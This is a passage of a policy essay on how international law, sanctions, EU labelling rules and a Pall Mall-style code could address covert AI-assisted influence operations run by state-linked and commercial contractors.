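During protests, the Dark Clark operators released a fake recording about La Paz's water supply. To test whether this could count as unlawful intervention, suppose a Russian agency ordered it. OpenAI did not attribute the operation to any agency, and without that assumption the claim would fail immediately.

How to deal with protesters is for Bolivia's government to decide, so the recording meets the court's first condition. Coercion is harder to show because nobody threatened the government, which denied the story. But residents who believed the recording might have joined the protests, and large enough protests can force a government to change course or resign.

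Lawyers disagree about when manipulating public opinion in another state counts as prohibited intervention. CEDEM, a Ukrainian legal organisation, reports that the Dutch foreign ministry asks whether the aim is to change the target state's behaviour. It also reports that the legal scholar Michael Schmitt considers it improper intervention to seek regime change by manipulating public opinion before an election. CEDEM objects that he does not specify which kinds of manipulation count. Wheatley (2020), in *Foreign Interference in Elections under the Non-intervention Principle*, goes further and treats disinformation campaigns as coercive if they are intended to manipulate a population's views or paralyse policy. *Covert Deception, Strategic Fraud, and the Rule of Prohibited Intervention* calls coercion ill-defined and would extend the rule against intervention to strategic covert deception,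 noting that other areas of law often regulate deception.

| Reading | Question about the recording | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch government | Did the sponsor want to change what Bolivia's government did? | Possibly, but nobody has published the orders |
| Schmitt | Did it seek regime change by manipulating opinion before an election? | Probably not, since it targeted protests |
| Wheatley | Did it aim to manipulate the population's views or paralyse policy? | Probably yes |
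| *Covert Deception* | Was it part of a strategic campaign of hidden deception? | Probably yes |

The evidence about the sponsor's aims is limited. Antoniuk reported that Dark Clark mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation, although some of its work seemed designed to influence domestic politics in Bolivia and Argentina.

If manipulating a population's views is enough, as the broader readings hold, a government could call a foreign broadcaster's misleading documentary an unlawful intervention. A rule limited to covert deception would reduce that risk because it would apply only when the source is hidden. It would still need a threshold, or even a crude fake with 57 views could become an international dispute.

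A sovereignty claim would avoid the argument about coercion. It would be strongest if the recording had disrupted a public service, for example by causing enough hoarding that the utility had to ration water, but the published accounts mention no such disruption. A UN norm protects critical infrastructure such as water systems from online attack, but a false claim about the water supply does not damage the system itself.

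Human rights law matters more for Bolivia's response. Its government could deny the story, ask platforms to remove the fake accounts and prosecute the forgers, but it would struggle to justify jailing frightened residents who forwarded the recording.

Governments have done little to settle these disagreements. Benincasa observed in *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Disinformation and International Law* (2023) that states had never directly alleged that such operations violated international law, and urged democracies to clarify which operations they consider coercive. The legal scholar Lipovský notes that Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the 2024 presidential election, citing foreign interference. But the court applied Romania's constitution, so its decision does not settle what international law forbids.

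### Private operators and deniable contractors

The La Paz test assumed that a state was involved, which becomes harder to prove as firms, parties and volunteers adopt the same techniques. The rule against intervention binds states, and a private operator's conduct counts as a state's only if the operator acts on that state's instructions or under its direction or control. In the Nicaragua case, the court ruled that American support for the contras was itself an intervention. But it did not hold the United States responsible for the contras' own abuses, because it found no proof that Washington had effective control over them.

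If the dam campaign's communications firm worked from a third country, the neighbouring government would need the firm's contracts and messages to show that the energy ministry ordered the fake farmer personas. The ministry could reply that it funded a cultural foundation and knew nothing about any farmers, and it may indeed not have known the details.

LKM, the French agency with 70 fake news sites, is a harder case because Anthropic found no evidence that any government directed the network. Bayer asks whether international law can address foreign interference by private actors, starting from the limits of national legislation. Those limits matter most when the operator and its audience are in different countries, because police in the audience's country can't search an office abroad.

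Some vendors work from democracies. OCCRP's *Hacks, Bots and Blackmail* describes Team Jorge, an Israeli group that pitched its services to reporters posing as clients who wanted to disrupt an African election. On a video call in July 2022, a member described intimidating opponents and creating an atmosphere in which nobody would vote. Even if the reporters had been real clients acting for a government, the targeted country would have needed Israel's help to investigate.

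### What due diligence would require of France and Turkey

Due diligence is the idea that a state must not knowingly let people use its territory to violate other states' rights. It concerns what the host government does about a vendor, so the target may not have to prove who hired the vendor. The International Court of Justice applied this idea in 1949, when it held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships about mines in its waters.

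Governments disagree about whether this is a binding duty online. France has said it is, while Britain and Israel have said state practice does not yet establish such a duty. The UN norm is voluntary. It also covers only internationally wrongful acts, which must be committed by states, so LKM's work would fall outside its wording if LKM had no state client. Some lawyers would close this gap by asking whether the conduct would have been unlawful if France had done it, but the answer would again depend on the disputed question of coercion.

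Due diligence requires reasonable effort rather than success, and the duty begins when a state knows about the activity. France and Turkey can't monitor every marketing agency, but since September 2026 both have had a public report that names a company on their territory. Anthropic says it also shared intelligence with authorities where appropriate, but doesn't say which ones. A government that gets such a warning could ask the company who its clients are, preserve its records, alert the countries it targeted and prosecute any crimes.

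Prosecutors may find it difficult to identify a crime to charge. The EEAS suggests using existing offences such as fraud, illegal financing and cybercrime. Turkish prosecutors could examine how BBS, the Istanbul company, obtained millions of Malaysian voter records. French authorities could look into LKM's rewriting of real journalists' articles. Neither investigation would deal directly with the invented people. It may also be unclear which French office should take the LKM case, because VIGINUM looks for foreign interference against France, and LKM was a French company writing largely about other countries.

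Governments could misuse new offences. A 2022 Turkish law punishes spreading false information about security or public order with up to three years in prison, and prosecutors have used it against journalists. International pressure to act against companies like BBS could give a government an excuse to pass similar laws. A safer law would punish concealment rather than false information, and would require firms to keep records of clients who buy political work aimed at another country.

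### The reciprocity problem

A government that calls fake personas unlawful has to stop using its own or explain why they are different, which may be one reason governments so rarely make the accusation. In *Hacking the Domaine Réservé*, Ossoff (2021) describes the principle of non-intervention as a limited deterrent, and notes that states have always disputed its content and that powerful states such as the United States have not historically been its strongest proponents.

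The United States has used the methods it condemns. In 2022, Meta linked an influence network to people associated with the US military. Reuters reported in 2024 that the military had run a covert campaign against China's Sinovac vaccine in the Philippines during the pandemic, using at least 300 fake accounts on X. The same year, The Intercept reported on a procurement document in which US special operations forces sought technology to create convincing online personas, including faces, video and audio of people who do not exist. The stated purpose was to gather information from public forums, but the same personas could also post propaganda. The document does not establish that the forces used the technology.

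The United States would find it awkward to support a rule that condemned operations linked to its own partners. Citizen Lab considered an Israeli agency or contractor the most likely operator of PRISONBREAK, and Anthropic linked the "Deadshot" operation to Emirati officials.

Defensive research can also look threatening to other countries. *Irregular Warfare, Part Two* (Garcia and Giordano, 2026), an essay published by the US National Defense University, calls for a national research programme on AI in irregular warfare, including detection, attribution and work on resisting influence. It presents the programme as a response to China, Russia and Iran, and does not propose fake personas. Still, a rival government might doubt that research into how people resist persuasion would be used only for defence.

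Influence operations by democracies make other governments less likely to believe a promise of restraint that nobody can verify, but they do not make Russian or Chinese operations lawful.

### Four positions on a new norm

A complete ban on covert synthetic personas would be simple to state. It would target behaviour, so nobody would have to decide whether a post was true, and honest political campaigns have little need for fake personas. But police and intelligence services use false identities to investigate terrorists and child abusers. They would demand an exception, which influence operators in the same agencies could exploit. A ban that covered only AI personas would also not apply to human troll farms.

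Governments might accept a narrower promise not to forge official voting information or safety information during an emergency. The La Paz recording and the PRISONBREAK posts that told people in Tehran the area around a bombed prison was safe would both break that promise, and few governments would want to defend either in public.

Such limits would miss much of the interference if they applied only close to a vote. The EEAS describes a pattern in 2025 elections in which Russian operators discredited political leaders months in advance, exploited domestic divisions during the campaign, and attacked the integrity of the vote in the final weeks. Critics could also object that forbidding lies about polling stations seems to permit all other lies.

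Supporters of transparency rules would require only that operators disclose AI-made material and political sponsors. This approach poses the least danger to free expression and gives honest companies a standard to follow, but covert operators won't disclose anything.

Opponents of any new norm argue that states would break it, use it to censor, or both. Secrecy makes cheating easy, but a norm can be useful even when governments break it, as the ban on torture is to victims and courts. The censorship argument is more serious. According to the EEAS, Russia has used foreign-agent, extremism, treason and terrorism laws against more than 1,000 people and organisations. A treaty against foreign manipulation could make such prosecutions seem legitimate.

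Broad rules are the easiest for governments to misuse against their critics. A government would find it hard to stretch a ban on forged polling instructions to cover a critical newspaper. Narrow, year-round limits on forged voting and safety information therefore look like the best place to start, although nobody has shown that states would observe them.

### Whether the current tools change behaviour

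The EEAS wants sponsors of influence operations to lose more than they gain. Deniable contractors make this harder because they weaken every penalty that depends on identifying the sponsor. In a hypothetical case, an operation is worth 10 units to its sponsor, which would lose 30 if publicly blamed. If the chance of blame is 20%, the expected loss is 6, so the sponsor goes ahead. If a contractor reduces the chance to 10%, the expected loss falls to 3, and other governments would have to raise the loss from blame above 100 to deter the operation.

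**Public attribution** has a mixed record. The EEAS acknowledges that exposure alone does not stop operations, and Russian contractors have even counted Western press coverage as a success. The clearest sign of an effect comes from the United States, where the Pentagon ordered a review of its clandestine information operations after Meta and Twitter removed the American network in 2022, according to The Washington Post. Exposure may work better on governments that answer to journalists and legislators, though the special operations document suggests that interest in fake personas continued after the review.

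Governments can also abuse attribution. In 2025 Russia's foreign intelligence service issued false or unsubstantiated claims of EU and NATO plots in Moldova, Serbia and Georgia. Unless accusers publish evidence, governments outside the dispute have little basis for deciding whom to believe.

**Sanctions** are a more direct penalty. The EU has listed about 150 people and organisations for manipulation and interference under its Ukraine sanctions, more than 50 under a programme on Russia's destabilising activities, and 12 people under its Belarus sanctions. The measures can freeze assets, ban travel and stop European companies from providing services to those listed. All member states must agree to each listing.

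The EEAS gives no before-and-after figures, but the Social Design Agency offers a rough test of whether sanctions work. The EU sanctioned the agency in July 2023 over RRN, one of the fake outlets tied to Doppelgänger. RRN was still publishing in 2025, and in 2026 Meta was still finding campaigns by the people behind Doppelgänger. Sanctions may have reduced their activity but evidently did not stop it. A commercial vendor with European clients and bank accounts would have more to lose from sanctions than a Moscow contractor working for the Kremlin.

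The **labelling** rules in the EU's AI Act require suppliers to embed signals that let software recognise AI output, and require users to disclose deepfakes. Users must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. LKM's software published articles without an editor, so they would not have qualified for that exception.

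The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties, which leaves little time to measure their effect. They could help platforms detect videos from commercial avatar services, but an operator running an altered open-weight model at home can leave out the signal. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so European governments have exempted some of the personas that a reciprocal norm would need to cover.

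UN texts are broader and weaker. In 2024 the Secretary-General published voluntary principles for information integrity, and member states adopted a Global Digital Compact with commitments on the same subject. Neither includes penalties, and there is no good evidence that either has stopped an influence operation.

Security talks at the UN have also set the subject aside. *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), summarises the first full meeting of a new permanent forum on state behaviour online, held in July 2026. Delegates named disinformation, state proxies and commercial hacking tools among their main concerns, but the forum's two working groups will concentrate on protecting critical infrastructure and building the capacity to do so. States also wanted to avoid repeating discussions about AI taking place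 elsewhere in the UN.

**Company commitments** have produced some short-term changes in operators' behavior. For example, A2Z's known accounts fell silent for most of a summer after OpenAI's ban. Joint promises are harder to assess. In Munich in February 2024, twenty technology companies pledged to work against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. But the companies reported on their own progress, and nobody can know how those elections would have gone without the pledge.

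### The Pall Mall comparison

Commercial hacking tools have spread through a market much like the one for influence-as-a-service. Private vendors sell to governments, which can then deny what the vendors do. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports a British intelligence estimate that about 100 countries have bought such tools. The Pall Mall Process began in 2024 and produced a voluntary code for states in 2025, which 27 countries have signed. Guidelines for companies followed in November 2026.

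Several parts of the code would work well for influence vendors. Governments can exclude irresponsible companies from public contracts, require their suppliers to know their customers, and help victims seek redress. A procurement check would have been useful when BBS sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator. The code also encourages governments to deter former officials from using their hacking skills irresponsibly. A similar rule for people leaving military propaganda units would address one way techniques spread, the movement of staff.

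Export controls would be harder to extend from spyware to influence tools. Spyware is a specialised product, and a licensing office can ask who will use it and why. BBS's election platform might be specialised enough to license in the same way, but LKM combined ordinary web hosting, search-engine marketing and a language model that millions of people use. Requiring licences for all of these would burden every advertising agency. An influence firm could also move abroad more easily than a company that depends on scarce hacking specialists.

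The Process also depends on the right governments and companies choosing to support it. Martin (2026), in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*, reports that only 14 governments endorsed the company guidelines at a conference attended by 43 countries. The guidelines have no penalties, and any pressure has to come from governments that buy the tools or license their export. Israel and India, where important vendors are based, do not take part. Israel's absence would matter for influence work too, because Team Jorge and Stoic are Israeli. The Record also noted that the companies taking part were not the ones causing concern.

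Supporters of the Process can point to some progress, but so far there is no good public evidence that it has reduced abuse. Alexandra Paulus, a researcher at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, told Panagiotopoulos that drafting the code for states had started new debates inside governments, but warned that the code would have few political consequences without an accountability mechanism. The United States has endorsed the company guidelines, as Starks (2026) reported in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center told Starks that countries were taking steps at home, but with no clear way to track them.

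Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a law professor and former UN special rapporteur, thinks the Process encourages further use of spyware by treating it as normal. An article in Lawfare argues that the Process's idea of "responsible use" is unclear and questions whether governments can shape the open market without pushing some of it underground. Ní Aoláin's objection would be stronger for fake personas. Police can get a warrant to hack a suspect's phone, but it is hard to think of a comparable justification for inventing voters. A code for influence vendors should therefore forbid hidden identities in political work for clients, rather than try to define their responsible use.

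The Process does not cover tools that governments develop themselves. A code for influence vendors with the same gap could restrict what a small country buys without limiting the in-house operations of China, Russia and the United States. Participants have accused Britain and France of restricting other states' access to hacking tools while promoting their own industries. Governments would have a better case for asking others to accept a code for influence vendors if they applied the same limits to their own agencies.
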